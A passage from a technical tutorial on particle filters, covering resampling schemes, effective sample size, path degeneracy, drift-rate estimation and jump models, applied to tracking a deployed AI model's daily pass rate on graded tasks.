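Without resampling, an operator would need about 13,000 particles to keep the relative error at 10% after 100 days, and more than 5 billion after a year. With daily resampling, the days' contributions to the relative variance add instead of multiplying. The variance after $t$ days with $N$ particles is then roughly $0.05t/N$, so about 1,800 particles are enough for the year. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because successive days in a real filter are not independent. But *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela,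 Johansen and colleagues, 2019) likewise states that without resampling the variance grows exponentially with time "in most cases". An exception is a run of outcomes that carry no information, which would leave the weights equal.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of degeneracy is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(w^{(i)}\right)^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the worked example, the four particles had weights of 0.624, 0.327, 0.048 and 0.002 after the model passed 20 of 50 tasks. The squares of these weights add up to about 0.498, so the ESS is about 2.0. An average over the four weighted particles is therefore roughly as noisy as an average over two independent draws from the filtering distribution.

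The ESS, like the weights it is computed from, can look fine even when all the particles are wrong. Suppose four equally weighted particles sit at 79.5%, 79.8%, 80.2% and 80.5%, and the model passes only 30 tasks. The new weights are still fairly even, and the ESS is 3.8 out of 4, but the probability of that count is below one in a thousand under every particle. The average likelihood, which the procedure records each day, reveals the misfit because it is only about 0.0006.

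A wrong observation model can also raise the ESS. If the operator enters the day's results as 4 passes in 5 instead of 40 in 50, the likelihood flattens and the weights stay nearly equal because most of the evidence has been left out. The ESS also returns to $N$ immediately after resampling, even if many of the particles are copies of one another. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (Vallivaara, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes loss of diversity in the weights from loss of diversity in the states, which it calls impoverishment. In the worst case, no particle remains near the true state, and recovery is difficult unless the operator spreads some of the particles out again.

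### Four resampling schemes

Resampling replaces the weighted particles with $N$ equally weighted copies, and the expected number of copies of each particle is $N$ times its weight. For the four particles, the expected numbers are 2.50, 1.31, 0.19 and 0.01. The actual number of copies must be whole, so some randomness is unavoidable, and resampling schemes differ in how much they add.

Multinomial resampling makes four independent draws, each picking a particle with probability equal to its weight. The heaviest particle gets 2.5 copies on average, but it has a 2% chance of disappearing and a 15% chance of supplying all four copies.

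Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of its expected count, so the heaviest particle is guaranteed two copies and the next is guaranteed one. The remaining place goes to one of the four particles at random, with probabilities equal to the fractional parts of their expected counts (0.50, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.01).

Stratified resampling lays the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1. The heaviest particle covers the stretch up to 0.624, the next runs to 0.951, and the remaining two cover the rest. The operator picks one random point in each quarter of the line and copies the particle whose stretch contains it. The first two points always land on the heaviest particle, and the third does about half the time.

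Systematic resampling draws a single random point between 0 and 0.25, then places the other three at intervals of 0.25 after it. Here the heaviest particle again gets two or three copies. The counts are 3, 1, 0 and 0 if the first point falls below about 0.124, and otherwise the heaviest particle gets two.

| Scheme | Copies of the heaviest particle | Copies of the next heaviest | Typical error added to mean reliability |
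|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 2.4 points |
| Residual | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.6 points |
| Stratified | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 | 1.3 points |
| Systematic | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.6 points |

The added error would be far smaller with thousands of particles. Every resampling scheme adds some error, so the operator should compute the day's estimates from the weighted particles before resampling.

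Douc, Cappé and Moulines prove in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (2016) that residual and stratified resampling never have a higher variance than multinomial resampling, whatever the weights and the quantity the operator is estimating. They also state that a stratified count always lies within one of its expected value. The variance result does not depend on this second claim, which the example above contradicts, since the particle with an expected 1.31 copies gets none about 10% of the time.

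Systematic resampling has no such guarantee, and Douc and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose the particles alternate between reliabilities of 60% and 80%, and those at 80% hold three-quarters of the total weight, spread evenly among them. The weighted mean is 75%. The evenly spaced sampling points line up with the alternating pattern, so either every copy comes from the particles at 80%, which makes the mean after resampling 80%, or exactly half do, which makes it 70%. The error is five percentage points however many particles there are. With 1,000 particles, multinomial resampling would typically be wrong by about 0.3 percentage points.

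This arrangement is unlikely to arise by accident, and shuffling the particles first removed the problem in simulations by Douc and colleagues. Systematic resampling remains popular because it is fast and usually accurate. Gerber, Chopin and Whiteley (2017) propose a replacement, SSP resampling, in *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods*. Like systematic resampling, it gives each particle its expected count rounded down or one more, but its error provably vanishes as $N$ grows, regardless of the particles' order.

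An operator tracking one number can use a simpler fix and sort the particles by reliability before resampling. Gerber and colleagues prove that systematic resampling then converges too. With stratified resampling on sorted particles, the variance of the resampling error falls faster than $1/N^2$, compared with the usual rate of $1/N$. Sorting 5,000 numbers once a day takes almost no computing time.

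### When to resample

Resampling every day adds noise on days when the weights are nearly even, so operators commonly resample only when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. The four particles have an ESS of 2.006, just above the threshold of 2, so the operator does not resample. If their values barely change overnight and the model again passes 20 of 50 tasks, the ESS falls to about 1.5 and the operator resamples.

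For the settled filter with 50 tasks a day, reliability near 80% and a drift rate of 0.1, the ESS is about 80% of $N$ after one ordinary day, based on a rough normal approximation. It falls below half of $N$ after four or five days, so an operator who resamples at that point would do so once or twice a week. This threshold is a convention. Vallivaara and colleagues, who locate robots and people indoors, instead resample whenever the ESS drops below 95% of the particle count.

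### Path degeneracy

Resampling keeps the current state well represented but degrades the filter's record of earlier states. Each resampling step discards some particles along with their histories, so the current particles share a single ancestor if traced back far enough. This loss of distinct histories is called path degeneracy.

Family lines merge faster when the ESS is lower. Under multinomial resampling, the chance that two new particles are copies of the same parent is the sum of the squared weights, or 1/ESS, which is about one half for the four particles. Koskela and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that with many particles the family tree approaches the Kingman coalescent, a standard model from population genetics. The number of steps back to the common ancestor of any fixed number of current particles is then proportional to $N$. For the whole population, Jacob, Murray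 and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, prove an upper bound proportional to $N \log N$. Simulations by Koskela and colleagues suggest that this bound could be lowered to one proportional to $N$. They used 8,192 particles, 40,960 time steps and 1,000 repetitions, and found the same scaling for all four resampling schemes.

For a reliability filter with 5,000 particles and an ESS of 2,500 at each resampling, the coalescent model implies that the particles' common ancestor is about 5,000 resamplings back. At one or two resamplings a week, that is well over half a century. But the stored histories lose diversity much sooner. After 100 resamplings, a little over a year, the 5,000 current particles would descend from only about 50 ancestors. An estimate of last year's reliability from the stored histories would depend on those 50 or so values, weighted unevenly because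 some ancestors have far more descendants than others.

Jacob and colleagues divide the particles' family tree into a trunk, the single line of descent shared by all particles, and a crown, the recent part where the lines are still separate. Under suitable conditions, the error in the estimate of the present state stays constant over time because it depends only on the tips of the crown. The error in estimates of whole histories typically grows at least as fast as the square of the elapsed time.

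An operator who wants a record of past reliability should therefore save each day's estimate on the day it is made. That estimate remains valid, although it cannot reflect later outcomes. Using later outcomes to date a past decline requires a separate backward calculation, which is easy on a grid if there is only one hidden quantity. Path degeneracy affects static parameters most, because their values never change after the first day.

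Resampling less often slows the merging but lets the weights degenerate further, so the operator has to balance the two. The resampling scheme also affects merging. Jacob and colleagues point out that when all the weights are equal, systematic resampling copies every particle exactly once, so no lines merge. Multinomial resampling would still discard more than a third of the particles by chance.

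### Forgetting the start

Each resampling introduces a small error that carries into the next day's calculation. These errors do not build up if the filter forgets its starting point, meaning that two filters with different starting distributions end up with nearly the same filtering distribution when given the same outcomes. In that case, an error made in March has almost no effect by summer, because it is equivalent to starting the filter in March from a slightly wrong distribution.

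The 50-task filter meets this condition in practice. It gives each new day about a quarter of the weight in its estimate, so an old error shrinks by about a quarter every day. About 6% of it remains after ten days and 0.02% after thirty. The random walk alone would not produce this forgetting, since it has no usual level to return to and its starting point has a permanent effect. The forgetting comes from new outcomes combined with drift, which makes old outcomes less relevant. If the operator sets the drift rate to zero, every past day counts equally, and errors fade slowly or accumulate.

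Many proofs about particle filters require stronger assumptions than this. For their bound on the common ancestor, Jacob and colleagues assume that the likelihood has a fixed upper limit and a fixed lower limit above zero for every state. This fails on the logit scale, because the probability of a count of 40 in 50 approaches zero as the state moves towards 0% or 100%. They note that their assumption excludes even the ordinary linear model with normal noise, although their experiments suggest that similar bounds might hold for nonlinear models with non-normal noise. According to Koskela and colleagues, many rigorous results on particle filters need similarly strong assumptions but still hold in practice when a model violates them. The evidence that a reliability filter's errors stay stable therefore comes partly from practical experience.

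### A very large batch of outcomes

Scheduled resampling cannot prevent a collapse that happens within a single update. *A population Monte Carlo scheme with transformed weights* (2012) measured this by weighting 1,000 samples with the likelihood of 1,000 observations, which left an average effective sample size (ESS) of only 1.5. Adding samples always raised the ESS, but very slowly when there were many observations.

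A filter that is already close to the right answer degenerates less than this. By the same normal approximation as before, the settled filter would keep about 27% of its particles with 5,000 graded tasks a day instead of 50, on a day when the results differed from its forecast by a typical amount. The risk of degeneracy is greatest when the particles are widely spread, as in the first week, or all in the wrong place, as after a model update.

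Overconfident scoring has the same effect as a large batch. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies particle filters whose particles are a language model's partial answers to a problem. A second model scores each step, and these scores determine the particles' weights. When the early scores are too confident, the particles collapse onto a few answers too soon. A reliability filter would be similarly overconfident if the operator counted 50 outcomes from near-duplicates of ten tasks as independent.

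A better proposal distribution can reduce weight degeneracy. The best proposal can rarely be computed exactly, so *Unsupervised Learning of Sampling Distributions for Particle Filters* (2023) trains neural networks to supply a substitute. For a single pass rate, the operator doesn't need a network, because a normal approximation to the likelihood gives a good proposal directly. This would raise the surviving share from about 27% to about 92% with 5,000 tasks a day, but only from about 80% to 84% with 50, which hardly justifies the extra code.

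The auxiliary particle filter, which Michael Pitt and Neil Shephard introduced in 1999, uses the day's count to choose which particles to copy before moving them. The operator first scores each particle by how well the count fits the particle's expected next position, which for a random walk is its current position. The operator then resamples using the old weight times this score, moves the copies, and gives each one a new weight equal to the likelihood at its new position divided by its parent's score. The division corrects for having already used the count in resampling.

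Suppose the deployed model passes 30 of 50 tasks. A particle at 70% gets a score of 0.037 and one at 80% gets 0.0006, so the first is about 60 times as likely to be copied. But a copy of the particle at 80% might step down to 75%, where the likelihood is 0.0077. Its new weight would be about 12.5, compared with 1 for a copy that stayed at 70%. A few such copies can dominate the average, so the score should fall off more gently than the likelihood. Looking ahead helps only if some particles are already near the right value or can reach it in one step.

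Resample-move methods restore variety after resampling by spreading out copies of the same particle. The operator proposes a small random change to each copy and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leaves the filtering distribution unchanged. *Sequential Monte Carlo on large binary sampling spaces* (2011) combines such moves with a gradual change of target, choosing each step small enough to keep the ESS from falling too low. An operator with 5,000 new outcomes could do the same by raising their likelihood to a small power, resampling and moving the particles, and repeating with larger powers until the power reaches one. These moves require extra likelihood calculations, and if they change only today's state, they do not restore the lost histories.

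### Many hidden quantities at once

Tracking many state variables can cause collapse even when each has only a modest amount of data, because a particle must be roughly right about all of them at once to keep much weight. Suppose an operator tracks separate abilities for different kinds of task, tests each on 50 tasks a day, and includes all of them in each particle. If the abilities are independent, the fractions of particles that remain effective multiply. With one ability, about 80% of the particles remain effective. With ten, about 11% do, and with a hundred, about two in ten billion.

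Beskos, Crisan and colleagues (2014) report in *A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* that when the information in the likelihood increases with the number of state variables $d$, a standard filter often needs a number of particles proportional to $\kappa^d$ for some $\kappa$ above 1. In the example above, $\kappa$ is about 1.25. They stress that the amount of information matters more than the dimension. A filter can work even with infinitely many state variables if the outcomes carry little information about most of them.

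If the abilities are independent, the operator can avoid the problem by running a hundred separate filters. The problem remains when the abilities are linked, for example by a shared component that moves them all together. Beskos and colleagues propose introducing the variables one at a time within each time step and resampling along the way, so that no single update has to use all the information. For two simple kinds of model, they show that the method stays stable with an amount of computation that grows with the square of $d$. It works well only if the likelihood divides into pieces that can be introduced gradually. The repeated resampling also causes path degeneracy among the variables, which they suggest countering with random moves.

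The other approach is the Rao-Blackwellised filter, which samples only the difficult part of the state and solves for the rest exactly, given that sample. This removes the variance that an ordinary filter adds by sampling the rest, but the variance from sampling the difficult part remains. *Rao-Blackwellised particle methods for inference and identification* (Lindsten, 2011) gives explicit expressions for the reduction. Each particle takes more computation, so a fair comparison holds total computing time fixed rather than the number of particles.

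### A filter for a single chain of reasoning

*Reasoning as a Dynamical System* (Abbas, 2026) applies this idea to a language model. Its filter tracks the model's progress through one written solution, step by step, to predict whether the answer will be correct. The discrete part of the hidden state is one of three modes: Normal, Insight or Backtrack. Given the sequence of modes, the continuous part follows a linear model with Gaussian noise. The observations are scores from a process reward model, a second model trained to rate individual reasoning steps.

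The particle filter therefore only needs to sample the modes. Each particle runs a Kalman filter for the continuous part, and its weight depends on how well its sequence of modes predicts the next score. *Deep Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filters for Time Series Forecasting* (Kurle, Rangapuram and colleagues) uses the same family of models and adds neural networks to handle more complicated observations.

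Abbas tested the filter on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its AUC was 0.850, comparable to strong existing methods, which means it ranked a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 85% of the time. It had a clearer advantage in calibration. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.111, compared with 0.305 for averaging the step scores and 0.311 for an exponentially weighted average. The filter could also give its verdict after 88% of the steps on average without losing accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.607, and was again far better calibrated than the averages.

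Rescaling the averages on labelled examples might close some of the calibration gap, because an average of step scores is not a probability that the final answer is right. An error of 0.111 is still large for decisions that depend on the exact probability. But the filter works without correct answers at the time of use, which would be useful to an operator grading live traffic.

Its time steps are the steps of one solution, and its observations are another model's assessments. A tracker of daily reliability uses graded outcomes instead, and pass counts only approximately meet a Kalman filter's assumptions. The two methods could still be combined in the same way, using particles to guess whether the served model has changed and a Kalman filter to estimate its ability between changes.

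## Estimating the drift rate and other fixed quantities

The filter needs a value for the drift rate σ, the standard deviation of the daily step on the logit scale. The earlier value of 0.1 was only an illustration, and in practice the operator has to estimate σ from outcomes. It is a static parameter, an unknown quantity in the model that does not change.

### Too small or too large

The drift rate determines how much weight the filter gives to each new day. For a random walk observed with normal noise, that weight is the Kalman gain, which Carvalho, Johannes and colleagues (2010), in *Particle Learning and Smoothing*, write as

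$$K = \frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the variance of the predicted state and $R$ is the variance of the day's measurement. With 50 tasks a day and reliability near 80%, $R$ is 0.125. A larger σ makes $P$ larger, so the filter trusts its prediction less and the new count more.

| | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to each new day | 8% | 56% |
| 95% interval around an estimate of 80% | 77% to 83% | 70% to 87% |
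| Estimate after one day with 35 passes | 79% | 74% |
| Estimate after seven days with 35 passes each | 75% | 70% |

The filter responds too slowly with σ = 0.03. A week after the true pass rate falls from 80% to 70%, the estimate is still five points too high, and its 95% interval of about 71% to 79% excludes the true value. With σ = 0.3, the filter reacts too strongly to random variation in the daily results. A model whose pass rate stays at 80% passes 35 tasks or fewer about one day in 16, and a day with 35 passes lowers the estimate by six points.

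If the true drift rate σ is 0.1, a filter that uses the right value has a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. The error rises to 3.9 points if the filter uses σ = 0.03 and to 3.6 points if it uses σ = 0.3. The operator therefore needs only a rough estimate of σ.

Even a rough estimate of σ takes months of data. The day-to-day change in the observed logit has a variance of $\sigma^2 + 2R$, or 0.01 + 0.25, so drift accounts for only 4% of it. By a standard large-sample approximation, the standard error of the σ² estimate after a month is about 0.01, as large as σ² itself. After a year, the standard error of the σ estimate would be about 0.014.

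### Adding the drift rate to each particle

The obvious way to estimate the drift rate σ is to make it part of the state. Each particle then carries a reliability and a drift rate, and particles with plausible drift rates should gain weight as outcomes arrive.

This fails because the drift rates never change. The operator draws 5,000 of them on the first day, and from then on resampling can copy or remove values but can't create new ones. Fearnhead and Künsch note that the filter often ends up with a handful of distinct values, or just one. The 50-task filter has only about 50 ancestors left after 100 resamplings, so at most about 50 drift rates would survive the first year or so. The true number would be lower, because drift rates that fit the outcomes poorly are more likely to be removed. Once a single value remains, the filter gives it a probability of 1, even if it is wrong.

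Estimates of the current state avoid this problem because the effect of old errors fades over time. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2015) explains that this doesn't happen for a fixed parameter, so a value lost in March is still missing in December. The paper cites a proof that, even without a hidden state, the variance of the resulting estimates grows at least polynomially with time, and faster when there are more parameters.

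### The Liu and West filter

Adding a little random noise to each particle's drift rate every day would restore variety. But this treats the drift rate as a quantity that changes, and the noise accumulates. If the standard deviation of each day's noise is a tenth of the current standard deviation of the drift rates, their variance grows by 1% a day. Without new evidence to narrow it, the variance would be about 38 times as large after a year.

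Jane Liu and Mike West's filter, published in 2001, cancels this growth by first shrinking the values towards their mean. Let $\theta^{(i)}$ be the logarithm of particle $i$'s drift rate, so that noise cannot make the rate itself negative. Let $\bar\theta$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of these values over all particles. The operator draws each new value from

$$\theta^{(i)}_{\text{new}} \sim N\!\left(a\,\theta^{(i)} + (1-a)\,\bar\theta,\; h^2 V\right), \qquad a = \sqrt{1-h^2}.$$

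Shrinking reduces the variance to $a^2V$ and the noise adds $h^2V$. Since $a^2 + h^2 = 1$, the total is still $V$. The operator sets both constants through a discount $\delta$:

$$a = \frac{3\delta - 1}{2\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.99$, this gives $a \approx 0.995$ and $h \approx 0.100$. Each value moves half a percent of the way to the mean, then receives noise with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the current spread.

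The method takes little more computation than an ordinary filter and works with any state-space model. But it has no theoretical guarantees, according to Fearnhead and Künsch, and its smoothing constant can be hard to choose. Kantas and colleagues add that the bias from the artificial noise is hard to quantify, although such methods can work satisfactorily in practice.

### Learning from summary statistics

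A different remedy is to estimate σ separately for each particle. If the operator could see the true path of reliability, they could easily estimate σ from the average of the squared daily steps. Each particle carries a guess at that path, so the same calculation can be applied to it.

With an inverse gamma prior on σ² (a standard family of curves for unknown variances) with constants $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, the distribution of σ² given a particle's path after $n$ days is

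$$\sigma^2 \mid x_{0:n} \sim \text{Inverse gamma}\!\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{n}{2},\;\; \beta_0 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t - x_{t-1})^2\right).$$

The particle only needs to store the sum of its squared steps. Each day the operator adds the newest squared step to the sum and draws a new σ² from this distribution, so the particles continue to have a variety of drift rates.

Geir Storvik's 2002 version of this idea moves the particles first and then resamples. Particle learning, by Carvalho and colleagues, first resamples the particles according to how well each predicts the new observation, then draws the new state using that observation. Its exact form requires formulas for both steps, which are not available for binomial counts. An operator tracking pass counts would have to approximate the formulas and correct the weights afterwards.

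Vieira and Wilkinson compared all three filters on real data streams, using 5,000 particles and resampling at every step. As a reference, they used a slow method that processes the whole record at once. The table shows the mean squared difference between each filter's estimated level and the reference for each series.

| Stream | Time steps | Liu and West | Storvik | Particle learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
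| Air temperature in Austin | 2,034 | 6.66 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| Hits on a World Cup web server | 743 | 3.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Delayed departures at JFK airport | 4,320 | 39.05 | 31.15 | 14.74 |

The Liu and West filter's parameter estimates tended to collapse to a single value after a few hundred steps, despite the added noise. The airport stream is the most similar to graded tasks, because each departure was either delayed or on time and the model used a random walk on the logit scale, plus a daily cycle. All three filters did badly on it. Part of the gap between the filters and the reference was unavoidable, because about 88% of the minutes had no departure and the reference could use later data the filters had not yet seen. The Liu and West filter's average effective sample size (ESS) on this stream was about 4,300 out of 5,000, which did not indicate that its estimates were poor.

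### The path degeneracy objection

Kantas and colleagues argue that every online Bayesian method in their review suffers from path degeneracy. Drawing new values of σ² does not solve the problem, because each draw depends on a sum over the particle's whole history, and resampling leaves the particles with shared histories.

If the operator of the 50-task stream could see reliability directly, 100 days of data would give an estimate of σ² with a standard error of about 0.0014. With pass counts alone, the standard error is about 0.0053, so more than nine-tenths of the variance comes from not knowing which path reliability took. The filter represents that part of the variance only through differences between the particles' stored sums. As the particles come to share ancestors, those differences shrink and the filter understates the uncertainty in σ². This is consistent with Vieira and Wilkinson's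 results on the temperature data, where both summary-statistic methods grossly understated the uncertainty in the measurement variance.

Carvalho and colleagues made the case for particle learning five years before the review. They argue that every new state replenishes the sums, so the sums behave like part of the moving state. They also argue that resampling first gives all particles equal weights at the end of each step, which prevents degeneracy in the parameter estimates. They accept that random error accumulates and that users must check it case by case. But the replenishment argument weakens with time, because after 300 days the newest step contributes only about 1/300 of the sum, and the particle has inherited the rest.

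Kantas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated linear model with normal noise, for which they could compute a near-exact answer. They ran it 100 times on the same 50,000 observations, with 5,000 particles. After about 15,000 steps, the variation between runs in the estimated squared drift rate rose steeply, while the spread within each run covered less and less of the true uncertainty. In a shorter test with 5,000 observations and 10,000 particles, the estimates were consistently inaccurate for one parameter and better for another. They conclude that users should apply these methods cautiously but not rule them out.

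At one update a day, 15,000 steps would take 41 years, but a busy service that updated its filter after every request could reach 15,000 in an afternoon. Even a daily tracker might have problems much sooner than 41 years. Carvalho and colleagues warn that errors accumulate faster when the drift is small relative to the noise. Drift and noise were equal in the long simulation, but in the 50-task stream the drift is less than a third of the noise.

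### One filter for each candidate value

SMC², which Nicolas Chopin, Pierre Jacob and Omiros Papaspiliopoulos published in 2013, runs a separate particle filter for each candidate drift rate, so it doesn't rely on a single set of shared histories. The operator starts by drawing, say, 1,000 candidates. Every day, each filter estimates the probability of the new count, and the operator multiplies that candidate's weight by the estimate.

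The candidates' weights also degenerate, so the operator resamples them when their ESS falls too low. The operator then proposes a new drift rate σ′ for each candidate and runs a new filter with it over the entire record. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the new value replaces the old one with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\hat p(y_{1:t} \mid \sigma')\, p(\sigma')}{\hat p(y_{1:t} \mid \sigma)\, p(\sigma)}\right),$$

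where $\hat p(y_{1:t} \mid \sigma)$ is the filter's estimate of the probability of the whole record and $p(\sigma)$ is the prior. The new values do not depend on old resampled histories, because each comes with a filter run from the first day.

These reruns get longer as the record grows, and each filter also needs more particles to keep its estimate accurate. Kantas and colleagues therefore say that SMC² is unsuitable for truly online use. This matters little for a tracker that updates once a day. With 1,000 candidates, 200 particles each and five proposals per candidate, a rerun over a year of data takes 365 million particle updates, which is manageable overnight.

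*Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) compared the Liu and West filter with a faster variant of SMC². The variant replaces each inner particle filter with an ensemble Kalman filter, which shifts simulated states towards the observation instead of reweighting them. Both methods were tested on one simulated epidemic with 60 daily case counts. The unknown parameters were the rate at which infected people became infectious, the rate at which they recovered, and the volatility of a drifting transmission rate. The Liu and West filter used a discount of 0.99 and 20,000 particles, according to the appendix (the main text gives 10,000). The SMC² variant used 1,000 candidate parameter sets with 200 simulated states each. The reference was a three-hour run of an offline method.

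The Liu and West filter consistently overestimated the recovery rate, and its intervals were wider and less stable. The SMC² variant was closer to the true values and agreed well with the reference on the last day. This is limited evidence for a reliability tracker, because it comes from a single simulated series and an epidemic model whose parameters are hard to tell apart, and because Temfack and Wyse were testing their own method. In two of their three simulations, the variant's estimates of the volatility, the counterpart of the drift rate σ, differed slightly from those of ordinary SMC².

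An operator who tracks a single pass rate can get the main benefit of SMC² without particles by running a grid filter for each of 50 candidate drift rates. This takes a few million multiplications a day. The method does no resampling, so it never drops a candidate, and the candidates' weights give the uncertainty about σ directly.

### Unknown task difficulties

If the filter uses task difficulties, these are static parameters too, and there may be hundreds of them, too many to include in each particle. Outcomes provide information only about the difference between ability and difficulty, so raising both by the same amount fits the data equally well. The operator has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

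Estimating the difficulties in advance, by running each task repeatedly on one frozen version of the model, is simpler. For a task that the model passes half the time, four attempts give a standard error of 1.0 on the logit scale, and 100 attempts give 0.2. With a fixed panel of tasks, these errors hardly matter for detecting change, because they are the same every day. If the operator instead draws 50 new tasks a day from a large pool, standard errors of 1.0 add about 0.02 to a daily measurement variance of 0.08. Unless the filter accounts for this extra noise, some of it will appear as drift.

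Some fixed quantities cannot be learned from the stream. Temfack and Wyse set the share of infections that get reported in advance, because a fall in reported cases could mean less reporting or less transmission. Similarly, a grader's error rate cannot be learned from pass counts alone, because a fall in passes could mean a stricter grader or a weaker model. The operator needs a sample of regraded answers to estimate the error rate.

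### Fitting on past data

Most operators would do well to estimate σ from past outcomes, hold it fixed in the daily filter and refit it periodically. To estimate it, the operator runs the filter over the past year with each of perhaps 15 values between 0.02 and 0.5. The operator then scores each value by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the filter gave to each day's outcomes, and keeps the value with the highest score.

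A particle filter makes these scores noisy. Kantas and colleagues point out that the estimated likelihood jumps even when the operator reuses the same random numbers, because a tiny change in σ can change which particles get copied. If the operator is tracking a single pass rate, a grid filter gives a smooth likelihood curve instead.

The fit also depends on the assumed noise. Daily counts from a fixed panel vary less than the binomial model implies, so a binomial fit would underestimate σ. The record should not span a known model update, because a single jump would look like faster drift.

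Vieira and Wilkinson conclude that online methods are justified for streaming forecasts but don't estimate parameters well enough to replace offline methods. Another family of online methods keeps a single estimate of σ and adjusts it after each observation in the direction that makes the data more probable. Kantas and colleagues report that these methods need more than 10,000 observations to converge, or over 27 years of daily counts.

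A fit to one year of data is accurate enough for the daily filter. If the true drift rate is 0.1, about 95% of such fits would give a value between 0.07 and 0.13, and using either endpoint would increase the filter's typical error by less than 4%. Refitting every few months is therefore enough as long as the drift rate stays the same.

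## Model updates and the Markov assumption

A drift rate fitted to quiet months describes slow movement, but providers also change models overnight. Such an update need not break the Markov assumption, which restricts what the next state can depend on but not how far the state can move. Reliability that usually drifts a little and occasionally jumps still satisfies the assumption, as long as the chance and size of a jump depend only on the present state. An update does break a transition model that allows only small steps, but that is easier to fix than a failure of the Markov assumption.

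### How far a small-step filter lags

Suppose reliability falls overnight from 80% to 65%, and the operator's filter has a drift rate σ of 0.05. The fall is 0.77 on the logit scale, more than 15 daily standard deviations, so the estimate reaches the new level through many small corrections.

The size of each correction depends on the Kalman gain $K = P/(P+R)$. Once the filter has settled, the variance that each update removes equals the variance that each night's drift adds, which gives

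$$P = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2 R}}{2}.$$

With 50 tasks a day, the measurement variance $R$ is 0.125 at 80% reliability and 0.088 at 65%, which gives a gain of about 0.13 at the old level and 0.16 at the new one. At a middle value of 0.14, a fraction $0.86^n$ of the gap remains after $n$ days. The filter closes half the gap in four to five days and 90% of it in about fifteen. After a week, its estimate is still near 70%. For roughly the first six days, its 95% interval excludes the true value.

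A larger drift rate σ would shorten the lag after an update but make the estimate noisier the rest of the time, so no single value suits both periods.

### A small chance of a large jump

The usual repair is to mix two kinds of step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \begin{cases} N(0, \sigma^2) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda, \\ N(0, \tau^2) & \text{with probability } \lambda. \end{cases}$$

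This jump model is still Markov. Suppose the daily jump probability λ is 1%, the jump size τ is 0.5, and the AI model's daily pass rate falls from 80% to about 65% and stays there. By a normal approximation, the probability that a jump has occurred rises from 1% to only about 3% after the first day. Such a small rise is reasonable, because an AI model still at 80% passes 33 tasks or fewer about one day in 70. The probability reaches 14% on the second day, 34% on the third and 67% on the fifth. The estimate closes half the gap in about three days and 90% of it in about a week, half the time the small-step filter needs.

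A particle filter may represent this model poorly because so few particles jump. Out of 5,000 particles, about 50 jump on a given night, in both directions and by varying amounts, and about six of them land between 60% and 70%. The first days' estimates then depend heavily on where those six land. The operator can make half of the particles jump and correct the weights, multiplying by 0.01/0.5 for particles that jump and by 0.99/0.5 for the rest. This puts about 300 particles between 60% and 70% without changing the assumed jump probability.

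Nemeth, Fearnhead and Mihaylova (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation*, use the new observation to choose between keeping a parameter's value and jumping to a new one. Their filter tracks a manoeuvring target whose turn rate stays constant, then changes abruptly. At each step, every particle gets a second candidate with a freshly drawn turn rate. The filter scores both candidates by how well they predict the observation. It multiplies the score of the candidate that keeps its turn rate by $1-\beta$ and the score of the one that jumps by $\beta$, where $\beta$ is the assumed chance of a change, then draws the new particles from the combined set. Applied to reliability, the method would generate 5,000 candidate jumps a day, of which about 600 would put reliability between 60% and 70%.

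The test by Nemeth and colleagues indicates that an operator needs to know the jump probability, β, only to within a factor of a few. Their simulated target changed its turn rate nine times in 400 steps, or about 2% of the time. Values of β between 0.01 and 0.05 gave the lowest errors. With β at 0.001, errors were larger after each change, but the filter kept tracking. The Liu and West filter and particle learning, which treat the turn rate as fixed, often collapsed, so setting β to zero is a serious mistake.

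### Rollbacks

The Markov assumption fails when the next reliability depends on something the current reliability doesn't capture. A rollback is the clearest example. Suppose version A passed 80% of tasks and its replacement, version B, passes 65%. If the provider rolls back to A, reliability returns to its level from weeks ago, 80%. Another model now at 65% would instead return to 70% if it had been at 70% before its update.

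Adding the missing information to the state restores the Markov property. The state becomes $(x^A, x^B, m_t)$, where $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two versions' levels and $m_t$ records which version is live. Only the live version's level enters the observation model. The next state again depends only on the current one, because the current state now includes the level that a rollback would return to.

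Storing a retired version's reliability level speeds up recovery after a rollback. Suppose the filter's estimate has settled near 65% when the provider restores version A, and the model then passes 40 of 50 tasks. That count is about 3.5 times as probable under a return to the stored level as under a jump of unknown size. Once the filter detects the rollback, it also returns to the old 95% interval of about 76% to 84% instead of estimating it again. The surrounding software may have changed in the meantime, so the operator should widen the stored distribution slightly. Storing a mean and variance for each retired version is also safer than relying on each particle's own copy, because path degeneracy leaves fewer distinct values once they stop changing.

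### Release schedules

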